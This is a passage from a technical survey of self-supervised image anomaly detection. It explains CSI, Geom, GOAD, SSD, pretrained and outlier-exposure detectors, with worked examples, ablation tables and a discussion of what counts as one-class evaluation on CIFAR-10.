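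The second loss trains the network to name the rotation. A single linear layer on top of the encoder gives one raw output per rotation, and a softmax turns the four outputs into probabilities. The loss is the average, over all $8B$ views, of minus the log of the probability given to the correct rotation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls-SI}} = -\frac{1}{8B}\sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}}\;\sum_{\tilde{x}_S} \log p(S \mid \tilde{x}_S)$$

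Here $\tilde{x}_S$ runs over the $2B$ views made from images at rotation $S$. Guessing gives a loss of $\log 4$, about 1.39, and a network that is 90% sure of the right answer has a loss of 0.11. Earlier detectors had already used rotation prediction by itself. CSI adds the two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSI}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{con-SI}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls-SI}}$$

Tack and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ in all their experiments, whereas DROCC's settings differ from class to class.

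Neither loss marks the upright image as the normal one, although Tack and colleagues describe the rotated copies as out-of-distribution relative to the original. Turning all the training photographs upside down would leave the same images in the enlarged batches and change only the names of the four rotation categories. So CSI learns features that depend on orientation, rather than learning to reject rotated dogs as DROCC learns to reject altered ones. To tell which way up a dog is, a network probably has to recognise things like heads and legs, which may also help it detect when they are missing.

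The benefit of the rotated copies seems to be specific to detection. Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR and CSI on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to each method's features. The classifier was right on 90.48% of images with SimCLR's features and 90.19% with CSI's, so the rotated copies did not improve the features for ordinary classification.

### How to choose the transformation

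CSI can use transformations other than rotation. Tack and colleagues want one whose results look unlike the normal class but still make sense as images. They measure the first property, which they call "OOD-ness", by training plain SimCLR on the normal class, scoring the original images and their transformed copies, and calculating the ROC-AUC for separating the two. A value of 50% means the scores do not distinguish the copies from the originals, and a higher value means the transformation moves images further from the normal class.

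The CSI paper tests six transformations on CIFAR-10. Cutout blanks out a patch of the image, Sobel filtering keeps mainly the edges, and "Perm" cuts the image into equal parts and shuffles them. In the table, the "extra view" column shows the mean one-class ROC-AUC when SimCLR is trained to ignore the transformation. The last column shows the mean when the transformation is used as a shifting transformation, as in CSI. Plain SimCLR scores 87.9%.

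| Transformation | OOD-ness | Used as an extra view | Used as a shifting transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel filtering | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Perm | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |

All six transformations improve detection at least a little when used as shifting transformations, and all but blur worsen it when used as extra views. The gap between the two uses is largest for rotation, at nearly 18 points. The two transformations with the highest OOD-ness also give the best results, but OOD-ness is a less reliable guide to the other four. Cutout, for example, has the third-highest OOD-ness and the second-lowest result.

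Researchers can calculate OOD-ness from just normal images and transformed copies of them, so choosing a transformation is one of the few design choices in this field that they can make without real anomalies. They still have to judge whether the transformed images make sense, because replacing every photograph with static would presumably give a very high OOD-ness and teach the network very little. Tack and colleagues also tested all six transformations on the real test anomalies, but this gave them no advantage in choosing rotation, because they would have chosen it from OOD-ness alone.

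A bad choice of transformation can make CSI worse than plain SimCLR. Tack and colleagues showed this with two collections of texture images, using one as the normal class and the other, of textiles, as the anomalies. Many textures look much the same when rotated, so CSI with rotation penalises the network for giving similar features to images that look alike. The OOD-ness of rotation was 50.6%, almost exactly chance, compared with 75.7% for Gaussian noise. Plain SimCLR scored 70.3%, CSI with rotation 65.9% and CSI with noise 80.1%. Tack and colleagues expect the same problem with photographs of steel surfaces and with aerial images, which are both common in practical applications.

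Combining rotation with a second transformation raises the CIFAR-10 result from 94.31% to between 94.60% and 94.66%. Tack and colleagues used rotation alone because it is simpler. They also tried real images from outside sources as additional negatives, but the results got worse. They attribute this to the contrastive loss also training the network to tell the outside images apart from each other, which does not help detection.

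### Scoring a test image

CSI's score has several layers. The innermost one combines two properties of a test image's feature vector $z(x)$: its cosine similarity to the nearest training image, and its norm. For training images $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the score is

$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \mathrm{sim}(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \|z(x)\|$$

For example, suppose a new photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.9 to the nearest training image and a norm of 20. Its score is 0.9 × 20 = 18. A photograph of a truck has a similarity of 0.8 and a norm of 12, so its score is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. The similarities are close, so most of the difference between the scores comes from the norms.

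This score uses the output of the projection head. Chen and colleagues discard the head after training because the features fed into it are better for tasks such as classification. Tack and colleagues keep it because training applies the contrastive loss directly to its output.

The next layer repeats the calculation for all four rotations and adds up the results:

$$s_{\text{con-SI}}(x) = \sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \lambda_S^{\text{con}}\, s_{\text{con}}(S(x))$$

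At each rotation, CSI compares the rotated test image with training images rotated by the same amount. The balancing weight $\lambda_S^{\text{con}}$ is 1 divided by the average norm of the training images' features at that rotation, which prevents a rotation with unusually long features from dominating the sum. If the average norm is 20 at every rotation, the dog's 18 becomes 0.9 and the truck's 9.6 becomes 0.48. If the other three rotations give the same values, the totals are 3.6 and 1.92.

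The rotation classifier supplies a second score:

$$s_{\text{cls-SI}}(x) = \sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \lambda_S^{\text{cls}}\, W_S f(S(x))$$

Here $W_S$ holds the classifier's weights for rotation $S$, so $W_S f(S(x))$ is its raw output for the correct rotation. The balancing weight is again 1 divided by the average of this output over the training images. An image scores highly if its outputs are as large as those for the normal class. Suppose the dog's outputs are 90% of the training average and the truck's are 50%. The weighted outputs for the four rotations then add up to 3.6 for the dog and 2.0 for the truck.

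The CSI score is the sum of the two parts, 7.2 for the dog and 3.92 for the truck. The score is defined so that the training images average 8. CSI repeats the calculation for several random alterations of the test image and averages the results.

During training, the size of the random crop varies between 8% and 100% of the image. Very small crops make the score noisy, so at test time Tack and colleagues fix the size at 54%, the middle of the range. This raises the CIFAR-10 result from 94.13% to 94.31%.

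### Why normal images have longer features

It is not obvious why the norm should help, since cosine similarity ignores it and doubling the length of a feature vector therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Tack and colleagues first suggest that making the features longer is an easy way to reduce the loss, and Salehi and colleagues repeat this in their survey, but it can't be literally true.

In an appendix, Tack and colleagues offer a more plausible version. Suppose the features of two views are a distance of 2 apart and the network has trouble bringing them closer together. Their cosine similarity is 0.98 if both have a norm of 10, but 0.995 if both have a norm of 20, because the same distance then corresponds to a smaller angle. So a network can make two views more similar by moving both away from the origin. Training moves the features of the normal class outward in this way, but not those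 of other images.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give a more precise explanation. Changing a vector's length has no effect on the loss, so the gradient never points along the vector, only at right angles to it. When the loss pulls $z_i$ towards its partner $z_j$ and the angle between them is $\phi$, the gradient has the size

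$$\frac{\sin \phi}{\|z_i\|}$$

By Pythagoras' theorem, a step at right angles to a vector makes it longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that takes such a step of length 1 then has length $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The features keep growing over many such steps, but more and more slowly because the gradient shrinks as the norm rises.

The features of common kinds of image get the most of these steps. Draganov and colleagues simulated this with four classes of artificial data, the largest making up about half of the examples and the next about a quarter. More common classes ended up with larger average norms. They also trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for 512 epochs. New CIFAR-10 images had slightly smaller norms than the training images, and CIFAR-100 images had much smaller ones. They found the same pattern with the two datasets swapped.

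Their proof applies to features that training changes directly. A real network can only change its features by updating weights that all images share, so a training step on one image can also increase the feature norm of an image the network has never trained on. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that anomalies will have smaller norms, and the evidence that they do is experimental.

Those experiments support the norm quite strongly. Tack and colleagues scored CSI's networks with each part of the contrastive score separately:

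| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 superclasses | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 90.12 | 86.57 | 83.18 |
| Norm only | 92.70 | 87.71 | 88.56 |
| Both | 93.32 | 88.79 | 89.32 |

The norm does better than the similarity on all three datasets, and adding the similarity to it gains about a point or less. Tack and colleagues also found that the norm separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better as training continues. This is encouraging for anyone measuring only the last checkpoint, since Deep SVDD can get worse with long training. However, they showed this for plain SimCLR trained on ten classes, and a network trained on a single class, such as dogs, might behave differently.

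### The cost of a test image

The evaluation command in the instructions for Tack and colleagues' code uses ten randomly altered copies of each test image. CSI runs each copy at four rotations, so one test image goes through the network 40 times, whereas DROCC needs a single pass. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so CSI needs 400,000 passes for each normal class.

CSI also has to store features of the training images so that it can find the one nearest to a test image. With 5,000 training images and four rotations, that means 20,000 feature vectors of 128 numbers each, or about 10 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. This amount is manageable for CIFAR-10, but storage grows with the training set.

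The storage is easy to reduce. Tack and colleagues clustered the training features at each rotation and kept only the cluster centres. With 50 centres per rotation instead of 5,000 features, the CIFAR-10 result fell from 94.31% to 94.22%. The same reduction to 1% lowered the ImageNet-30 result by about half a point. Scoring by the norm alone would need no stored features.

Reducing the number of passes lowers the results more. With one random alteration per rotation, or four passes per image, the result on CIFAR-10 is 92.22%, about 2 points lower than with 40. On the CIFAR-100 superclasses, it drops from 89.55% to 87.36%.

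### The training schedule

Tack and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and a two-layer projection head that outputs 128 numbers. They train from random weights for 1,000 epochs with LARS, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each layer. Chen and colleagues also used LARS to keep training stable with large batches. The learning rate, which sets the overall step size, rises to 1.0 over the first 10 epochs and then falls along a cosine curve. The momentum is 0.9 and the weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights, is $10^{-6}$.

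With 128 photographs per step, training on one CIFAR-10 class for 1,000 epochs takes about 39,000 steps. The network processes eight views of each photograph per epoch, or about 40 million views in all. Repeating this for ten classes and five trials brings the total to about 2 billion. Although the images are tiny, this much computing may discourage others from repeating the full experiment.

It is also easy to get the batch size wrong. Tack and colleagues' instructions are for running the code on four GPUs with 32 photographs each. Each photograph appears in four rotations, which gives the intended 512 instances (4 × 32 × 4). For one GPU, they tell users to delete the part of the command that launches four processes. Someone who does only that trains on 32 photographs per step, with 254 negatives for each view instead of 1,022. The intended total of 512 is in the instructions, so a careful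 reader would raise the batch size to 128.

The evaluation script has a similar problem. By default, it makes only one random alteration per rotation and varies the crop size. Tack and colleagues measured 92.22% under those conditions, so a re-run with the defaults could fall 2 points short of the published figure even if the training went perfectly.

Tack and colleagues have also released trained networks for one-class CIFAR-10, so others can check the scoring without training a model. A match would confirm that those weights reach the published figure, but would not show that the training recipe reliably produces such weights.

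### Reported one-class results

Tack and colleagues ran the one-versus-rest test on three datasets. For CIFAR-100, which contains 100 kinds of object, the test uses the dataset's 20 broader groups, or superclasses. ImageNet-30 has 30 classes of larger photographs. On all three datasets, the closest competing method is a detector that predicts rotations and shifts, sometimes with extra components.

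| Dataset | Training images per normal class | Trials | Closest rival | CSI | Range of CSI's class results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 5 | 90.1 | 94.3 | 86.4 to 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 2,500 | 1 | 79.8 | 89.6 | 81.5 to 97.5 |
| ImageNet-30 | about 1,300 | 1 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 73.8 to 99.8 |

CSI's lead is clearest on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, where it outperforms every other listed method on all 20. The paper reports only one trial each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30, so it doesn't show how much the result for a single class would change in a repeat. The averages over 20 or 30 classes should vary less.

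The CIFAR-10 errors are spread unevenly across pairs of classes. With cats as the normal class, the ROC-AUC is 67.0% against dogs but above 90% against ships. The result for a pair can also depend on which class is normal. A detector trained on trucks scores 72.3% against automobiles, while one trained on automobiles scores 95.0% against trucks.

DROCC's 74.2% and CSI's 94.3% aren't directly comparable because DROCC used the small LeNet network, while CSI used the much larger ResNet-18 and a very different training schedule. Without a test of both methods on the same network, we can't tell how much of the 20-point gap comes from the rotated copies.

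### What each part contributes

Tack and colleagues use the same network throughout their ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each one adds. Each version in this table uses the score that matches its loss.

| Training loss | Mean ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | 87.9 |
| Rotation prediction only | 88.6 |
| Contrast with rotated copies | 91.6 |
| Both (CSI) | 94.3 |

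SimCLR without rotation does better than Golan and El-Yaniv's 86.0%, though again with a different network. Treating the rotated copies as separate images adds 3.7 points, and predicting the rotation adds another 2.7. The score changes along with the loss, so these gains come from both better scoring and better features.

A second set of ablations keeps the fully trained CSI network and changes only the score:

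| Score | Mean ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Similarity times norm, single image | 91.3 |
| The same, over rotations and random alterations | 93.3 |
| Rotation classifier, over rotations and random alterations | 93.8 |
| Full CSI score | 94.3 |

The rotation classifier does slightly better here than the contrastive score. It reaches 93.8% by itself, and adding the contrastive score raises that by only half a point. But a network trained only to predict rotations scores 88.6%, so the contrastive loss seems to help mostly during training, by giving the rotation classifier much better features.

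The first row, at 91.3%, uses neither rotations nor random alterations, while the row at 93.3% uses both, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the increase.

The balancing weights barely change the result on CIFAR-10, from 94.28% to 94.31%. They add about 0.6 points on each of the other two datasets because average norms and classifier outputs vary more between rotations there.

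Tack and colleagues measured nearly all of these variants on the same CIFAR-10 anomalies as the headline result. Reporting the best variant can bias the figure upwards, as choosing a checkpoint on the test set does. This bias can't explain CSI's lead over plain SimCLR, because the differences between the main versions are much larger than the run-to-run variation. It could matter for gains of a few tenths of a point, such as the one from fixing the crop size.

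### The labelled version

CSI also has a version for training data with class labels, which is a different task from one-class detection. It builds on supervised contrastive learning, which treats all images of one class as partners. Tack and colleagues combine the class with the rotation, so ten classes and four rotations make 40 categories. An image of an upright dog then has other upright dogs as partners and upside-down dogs as negatives. Because this loss already separates the rotations, they leave out the rotation-prediction loss. They train the encoder for 700 epochs and then fit linear classifiers to its features for another 100.

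The detection score is the largest class probability, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's method. The best variant averages the classifier's outputs over the four rotations, which takes four times as long. Tack and colleagues report the results below with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. Calibration error is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

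| Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error | ROC-AUC against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.0 | 6.44 | 85.8 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 93.8 | 5.56 | 88.6 |
| Labelled CSI | 94.8 | 4.40 | 90.5 |
| Labelled CSI, averaged over rotations | 96.1 | 3.50 | 92.2 |

On ImageNet-30, labelled CSI reaches 97.8% accuracy when its predictions are averaged over rotations, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary classifier. Against eight outside datasets, its ROC-AUCs range from 88.9% to 98.3%, and the ordinary classifier's from 79.8% to 96.7%. Even without labels, CSI trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once reaches an ROC-AUC of 89.2% against CIFAR-100, higher than the ordinary classifier trained with labels.

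## Other self-supervised detectors and pretrained features

CSI trains one network both to tell images apart and to identify how each has been rotated. Older detectors only identified transformations. Other detectors from about the same time as CSI learned features by contrastive learning, then scored images with a separate statistical method. A third group uses a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. This group has the highest reported figures on one-class CIFAR-10, but researchers disagree about whether it should be compared with the others.

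### Naming the transformation

Golan and El-Yaniv's method, often called Geom, trains an ordinary classifier to predict which of 72 transformations was applied to an image. Each transformation combines an optional mirror flip, a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a shift to one of nine positions (2 × 4 × 9 = 72). Applying all of them to 5,000 photographs of airplanes gives 360,000 labelled training images. A collapsed network could do no better than chance, with a loss of $\log 72$, or about 4.3, so collapse is a poor solution here too.

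To score a test image $x$, Geom applies all $k = 72$ transformations $T_0, \dots, T_{k-1}$ and runs the classifier on each result. Let $\mathbf{y}(\cdot)$ be the classifier's list of $k$ probabilities. The simplest score is the average probability of the correct answer:

$$\hat{n}_S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left[\mathbf{y}(T_j(x))\right]_j$$

Identifying which transformation was applied to an image of a car probably requires recognising parts such as wheels, as with CSI's rotation classifier, so a photograph of a cat should get a lower score. To check this, Golan and El-Yaniv trained a classifier on handwritten 3s and then adjusted the pixels of a 0 to raise its score. The 0 started to look like a 3, while 3s hardly changed when adjusted the same way.

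The method depends on the classifier recognising which transformation was applied to a normal image. With 8 as the normal digit, 3 as the anomaly and mirroring as the only transformation, the ROC-AUC was 64.6%, because an 8 looks much the same in a mirror. Swapping the two digits raised it to 95.7%. Keeping 8 as the normal digit but replacing mirroring with a shift of 7 pixels gave 91.9%.

Geom's full score partly deals with such symmetries. For each transformation $T_i$, it fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over lists of numbers that add up to 1, to the classifier's outputs on the training images. The fit gives one parameter $a_{ij}$ for each answer $j$ that the classifier could give. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of answer $j$ for the test image after transformation $i$, the score is

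$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} (a_{ij} - 1)\log p_{ij}$$

Suppose there are only two transformations, and the classifier can't tell them apart on normal images, so it usually outputs (0.5, 0.5). The fitted parameters might be (10, 10). A normal image then contributes $9\log 0.5 + 9\log 0.5 \approx -12.5$ for the first transformation. An anomaly with the output (0.9, 0.1) contributes about −21.7, so it is scored as less normal. The simple score wrongly ranks the anomaly as more normal, because 0.9 is higher than 0.5.

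Golan and El-Yaniv describe the simple score as only slightly worse. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, found a larger difference. After reproducing the published numbers with the original code, they removed the Dirichlet step, and the CIFAR-10 mean fell from 86.0% to 81.6%. Automobiles fell from 95.7% to 83.0%, perhaps because a mirrored car still looks like an ordinary car. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothes, the mean fell from 93.5% to 79.8%, and one class had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. An implementation of Geom that uses the simple score could therefore score well below the published figure.

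Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, split the task between three output layers, or heads. These predict the rotation (4 options), the vertical shift (3) and the horizontal shift (3), for 10 outputs in total. The score is the sum of the probabilities of the correct answers over all 36 combinations of rotation and shift. Their CIFAR-10 mean is 90.1%, compared with 83.3% for the same network with rotations alone.

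They also used a deeper network than Geom's, so any difference from Geom's 86.0% may be partly due to the network. Golan and El-Yaniv noted that their results improved with a larger network.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the sum in their printed formula an anomaly score, but it is higher for normal images. They take the negative when they describe the rotation-only detector, and the full method needs the same minus sign. A program that follows the printed formula would rank the images in reverse order and turn 90.1% into 9.9%.

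### Measuring distance instead of confidence

Bergman and Hoshen identify a weakness in all these scores. A softmax gives the transformations probabilities that sum to 1, even for an image unlike any training image. Since training never covers such images, the probabilities for anomalies can be almost arbitrary, and may be high by accident.

Their method, GOAD, gives each transformation $m$ a centre $c_m$ in feature space, the average feature of all training images under that transformation. It trains the network to place each transformed image closer to its own centre than to any other by at least a margin $s$. If $d_j$ is the squared distance from the image's features to the centre $c_j$, the loss for an image under transformation $m$ is

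$$\max\Big(0,\; s + d_m - \min_{j \neq m} d_j\Big)$$

At test time, GOAD turns the distances into probabilities, with a small constant $\epsilon$ added for each of the $M$ transformations:

$$P_m = \frac{\epsilon + e^{-d_m}}{M\epsilon + \sum_{j} e^{-d_j}}$$

The anomaly score is the sum of $-\log P_m$ over all transformations, where $P_m$ is the probability of the correct answer for the test image under transformation $m$.

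Suppose there are two transformations, and a dog's features are at squared distances of 1 from the correct centre and 4 from the wrong one. The probability of the correct answer is 95%. A truck's features might be far from both centres, at squared distances of 100 from the correct one and 103 from the wrong one. Without $\epsilon$, the probability is again 95%, because it depends only on the difference between the squared distances, which is 3 in both cases. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the dog's probability barely changes, but the truck's falls to 50% because both exponentials are tiny compared with $\epsilon$.

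GOAD's CIFAR-10 mean is 88.2%. Bergman and Hoshen used the same network and the same 72 transformations as Geom, which makes the comparison between the two methods fairly clean. GOAD beats the full version of Geom by 2.2 points and the version without the Dirichlet step by 6.6 points. The gain over the full version is largest for frogs, at 6.6 points, and there is no gain for deer or dogs.

GOAD can also replace the geometric transformations with multiplication by random matrices, so it can be used on tabular data. This did not work well on photographs, because it scrambles the pixels and convolutional networks rely on neighbouring pixels staying together.

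### Learning features first and fitting the detector afterwards

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, train a network on a self-supervised task, discard the part that performs the task, and fit a simple one-class detector to the remaining features. They question whether a transformation classifier should produce the anomaly score, because a network that is good enough at predicting rotations might predict them correctly for anomalies too.

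One of their detectors is the one-class support vector machine. Another is a kernel density estimate, which measures how crowded the training features are around a test image:

$$\text{KDE}_\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{y}\exp\left(-\gamma\|f(x) - f(y)\|^2\right)$$

The sum runs over the training images $y$. A training image with the same features as $x$ adds 1 to the sum, and one with distant features adds almost nothing. The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly this contribution falls with distance.

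The table's columns compare two ways of scoring the same features, which come from a network trained to predict how far an image has been rotated.

| Test | Rotation classifier | Kernel density estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 | 94.6 |
| Cats against dogs | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| Faces, with glasses as the anomaly | 51.4 | 77.4 |
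| Factory defects (MVTec) | 71.0 | 83.5 |

The density estimate does better on every test. The difference is largest for the faces, where the rotation classifier is close to chance. This makes sense, because glasses don't make it harder to tell which way up a face is. The features still contain information about the glasses, but the rotation score doesn't use it. Adding a projection head during rotation training, as in SimCLR, raises the CIFAR-10 result to 91.3%.

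Sohn and colleagues raise two objections to using contrastive learning on a single class. It pushes images of that class apart, and with very large batches, its ideal solution spreads the features evenly over a sphere, so every possible anomaly lies close to some normal image. In their experiments, the output of SimCLR's projection head became more evenly spread as the batch size grew, and detection using that output fell almost to chance.

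They switch to small batches of 32, take the features from before the projection head, and treat rotated copies as separate images, which they call distribution augmentation. This last change is essentially CSI's first loss, which the two groups developed at the same time. The rotated copies take up part of the sphere, so the upright images occupy a smaller part of it and anomalies have more room to lie apart from them. On CIFAR-10, adding rotated copies raises the mean from 89.0% to 92.5%.

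The two groups explain the benefit differently. Tack and colleagues think of the rotated copies as artificial anomalies. Sohn and colleagues got 90.7% by treating only mirrored copies as separate images. A mirrored dog still looks like a normal dog, so at least some of the benefit doesn't come from the copies resembling anomalies. Adding rotated copies raised the result to 93.7%, with a single pass through the network per test image. Averaging 25 such networks gave 94.6%, slightly above CSI's 94.3%, which takes 40 passes through one network.

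Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, also train with a contrastive loss first. They then group the training features into clusters and score a test image with features $z_x$ by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster:

$$s_x = \min_m \,(z_x - \mu_m)^\top \Sigma_m^{-1}(z_x - \mu_m)$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the centre of cluster $m$ and $\Sigma_m$ is its covariance matrix, which describes how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to that spread. For example, if a cluster has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, two test images can both be at a Euclidean distance of 5 from the centre but score differently. The one in the wide direction scores $(5/10)^2 = 0.25$, and the one in the narrow direction scores $(5/1)^2 = 25$.

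Sehwag and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 and tested how well each direction in feature space separated it from CIFAR-100. The directions with the most variation, which dominate Euclidean distance, separated the two datasets worst. Their algorithm also addresses the choice of threshold, which most other work leaves out. It holds back some normal images for calibration and takes the required acceptance rate as an input.

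### What the separation does for stability and stopping

In Deep SVDD, a single loss shapes the features and shrinks the sphere around them, so the network can lower the loss by discarding information. A two-stage method removes this incentive by freezing the features before fitting the detector. The detector is also easy to fit. A one-class support vector machine has a single best solution for given settings, a kernel density estimate needs no training, and a Mahalanobis distance needs only means and covariances. None of them requires choosing a checkpoint for the second stage.

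Sohn and colleagues train the first stage for 2,048 epochs by default, with a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve. The weight updates are tiny by the end, so the last few checkpoints should be nearly identical, and it shouldn't matter much which one is used. This doesn't show that training for 2,048 epochs works better than training for 500.

Performance on the training task, measured on held-out normal images, is only a limited guide to detection performance, because a network can keep improving at the task while its features become less useful for detection. Sohn and colleagues saw something similar when they made the projection head deeper. Detection got worse when they used the head's output but improved when they used the features before it. They suggest that the head's output becomes too specialised for the training task. Taking features from an earlier layer may therefore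 also reduce the harm from training for too long, though this result comes from varying the head's depth, not the length of training.

They also chose their other settings (learning rate, head depth, temperature and batch size) using 500 normal and 500 anomalous images from CIFAR-10. They admit that this may violate the one-class assumption, but call supervised selection "inevitable" for deep networks. They kept the same settings for the other datasets, so those results, unlike the 92.5% on CIFAR-10, were not tuned on anomalies from the dataset being tested.

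### Starting from pretrained features

Some detectors use features from a network already trained on other data, most often ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. DN2 measures the distance between a test image's ImageNet features and those of the nearest training images. It reaches 92.5% on CIFAR-10, according to the leaderboard that Hayashi and colleagues reproduce. Goyal and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline, which compares raw pixels, averages 59.5%. The two scoring rules are nearly the same, so most of the 33-point difference presumably comes from the features.

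Pretrained features do not guarantee a good result. Sohn and colleagues fitted their detectors to ImageNet features and got only 80.0% on CIFAR-10. They kept the photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than the images ImageNet networks usually train on, which may explain some of the shortfall. Their own training method reached the same score with 100 training images.

*PANDA* (Reiss et al., 2020) continues training the pretrained network on the normal class so that its features gather around a centre, which brings back Deep SVDD's risk of collapse. Reiss and colleagues say that the features gradually lose the distinctions that made them useful, starting well before full collapse. One version of PANDA stops training after a fixed number of steps. Another penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task, a technique from continual learning, which studies how networks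 can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. *PANDA* reports 96.2% on CIFAR-10.

The mean-shifted contrastive loss adapts pretrained features by comparing their directions from the centre of the normal features. An ordinary contrastive loss measures directions from the origin, and pushing normal images apart by that measure would break up the tight group that the pretrained network has already formed. The reported figure for the mean-shifted loss is 98.6%.

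### Training with outlier images

Outlier exposure adds real images from another dataset to the training set as stand-ins for anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. They trained their transformation classifier to give every answer equal probability on these outliers, which raised its CIFAR-10 mean from 90.1% to 95.6%.

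Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, show how outliers can repair Deep SVDD. With $y_i = 1$ for a normal image and $y_i = 0$ for an outlier, their loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\|\phi(x_i)\|^2 - (1 - y_i)\log\left(1 - e^{-\|\phi(x_i)\|^2}\right)\Big]$$

Without outliers, this is the main term of Deep SVDD's loss with the centre at zero. An outlier at a squared distance of 3 from the centre adds about 0.05 to the sum, and one at 0.1 adds about 2.35. An outlier exactly at the centre makes the loss infinite, so mapping everything there is the worst possible solution. The CIFAR-10 mean is 95.9%, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD, though the outliers may not account for the whole difference.

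An ordinary classifier trained to separate normal images from the outliers did slightly better, at 96.1%. This is surprising because a collection of outliers can't represent everything that isn't a dog, so one would expect the classifier to miss unfamiliar kinds of anomaly. With only 128 outliers, it was competitive on CIFAR-10 with the best methods that used none, and with only 64 it beat earlier methods on ImageNet-30. When Ruff and colleagues blurred the 64 outliers, performance dropped quickly, so they suspect that a single photograph contains many useful examples of "not normal" at different scales. Hayashi and colleagues credit Liznerski and colleagues with a similar finding, that a few outlier images are enough for a high ROC-AUC.

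These results overturn an earlier conclusion by Hendrycks and colleagues that self-supervised training could beat a similar classifier trained with outliers. In their experiment, the classifier scored 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% on ImageNet-30. Ruff and colleagues repeated the test with the same kind of loss and got 95.8% and 97.5%. They could not establish why the scores differed, because the code for the earlier experiment was not public, but they suggest that it may not have balanced normal images and outliers in each batch.

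Ruff and colleagues say that their outliers include none of the classes that serve as anomalies in the test. This is hard to guarantee for CIFAR-10 because it is a labelled selection from 80 Million Tiny Images, and removing CIFAR-10's cat photographs from the larger dataset leaves other cat photographs in it.

### The dispute over what counts as one-class

Reported figures are even higher for CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with their captions. Liznerski and colleagues report 98.5% for zero-shot CLIP, which needs a description of the normal class in words but no CIFAR-10 training images. Further training with outlier images raises this to 99.6%.

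The table shows selected entries from the Papers With Code leaderboard for one-class CIFAR-10, as Hayashi and colleagues recorded it on 19 April 2024. Newer methods may have scored higher since then. The leaderboard collects results that researchers report for their own methods, so a high position is not evidence that anyone else has reproduced the result.

| Rank | Method | Data from outside the normal class | ROC-AUC |
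|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLIP with outlier exposure | Captioned photographs, outlier images | 99.6 |
| 3 | PANDA with outlier exposure | ImageNet, outlier images | 98.9 |
| 4 | Mean-shifted contrastive loss | ImageNet | 98.6 |
| 5 | CLIP, zero-shot | Captioned photographs | 98.5 |
| 9 | PANDA | ImageNet | 96.2 |
| 10 | CSI | None | 94.3 |
| 12 | DN2 | ImageNet | 92.5 |
| 13 | Distribution-augmented contrastive learning | None | 92.5 |
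| 17 | Rotation and shift prediction | None | 90.1 |
| 18 | SSD | None | 90.0 |
| 20 | GOAD | None | 88.2 |
| 23 | Geom | None | 86.0 |

Hayashi and colleagues disqualified the top nine entries. All nine use a pretrained network, and two also use outlier images. CSI, in tenth place, is the highest-ranked entry that learned only from the normal class. If the nine stayed in the comparison, new one-class methods would have to beat networks that have already learned from many classes. Hayashi and colleagues would allow pretraining on entirely artificial images, such as patterns generated from formulas, because these contain no real examples of another class.

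They accept that practitioners can use any network that helps, and even expect pure one-class methods to have little future in practice, because learning from other classes generally works better.

Both sides can be right, because the two figures measure different things. CSI's 94.3% measures what a network can learn from 5,000 photographs of one class. PANDA's 96.2% also reflects pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many of the animals and vehicles that serve as anomalies in CIFAR-10. PANDA's lead may not carry over to images that look nothing like ImageNet, such as medical scans.

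Hayashi and colleagues apply their rule for what counts as one-class to training images and pretrained networks, but not to the choice of settings. They list the method by Sohn and colleagues as one-class, although its learning rate and batch size were chosen partly by using 500 real anomalies. A detector can also pass if anomalies were used to decide when to stop training.

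## Choosing a checkpoint without seeing anomalies

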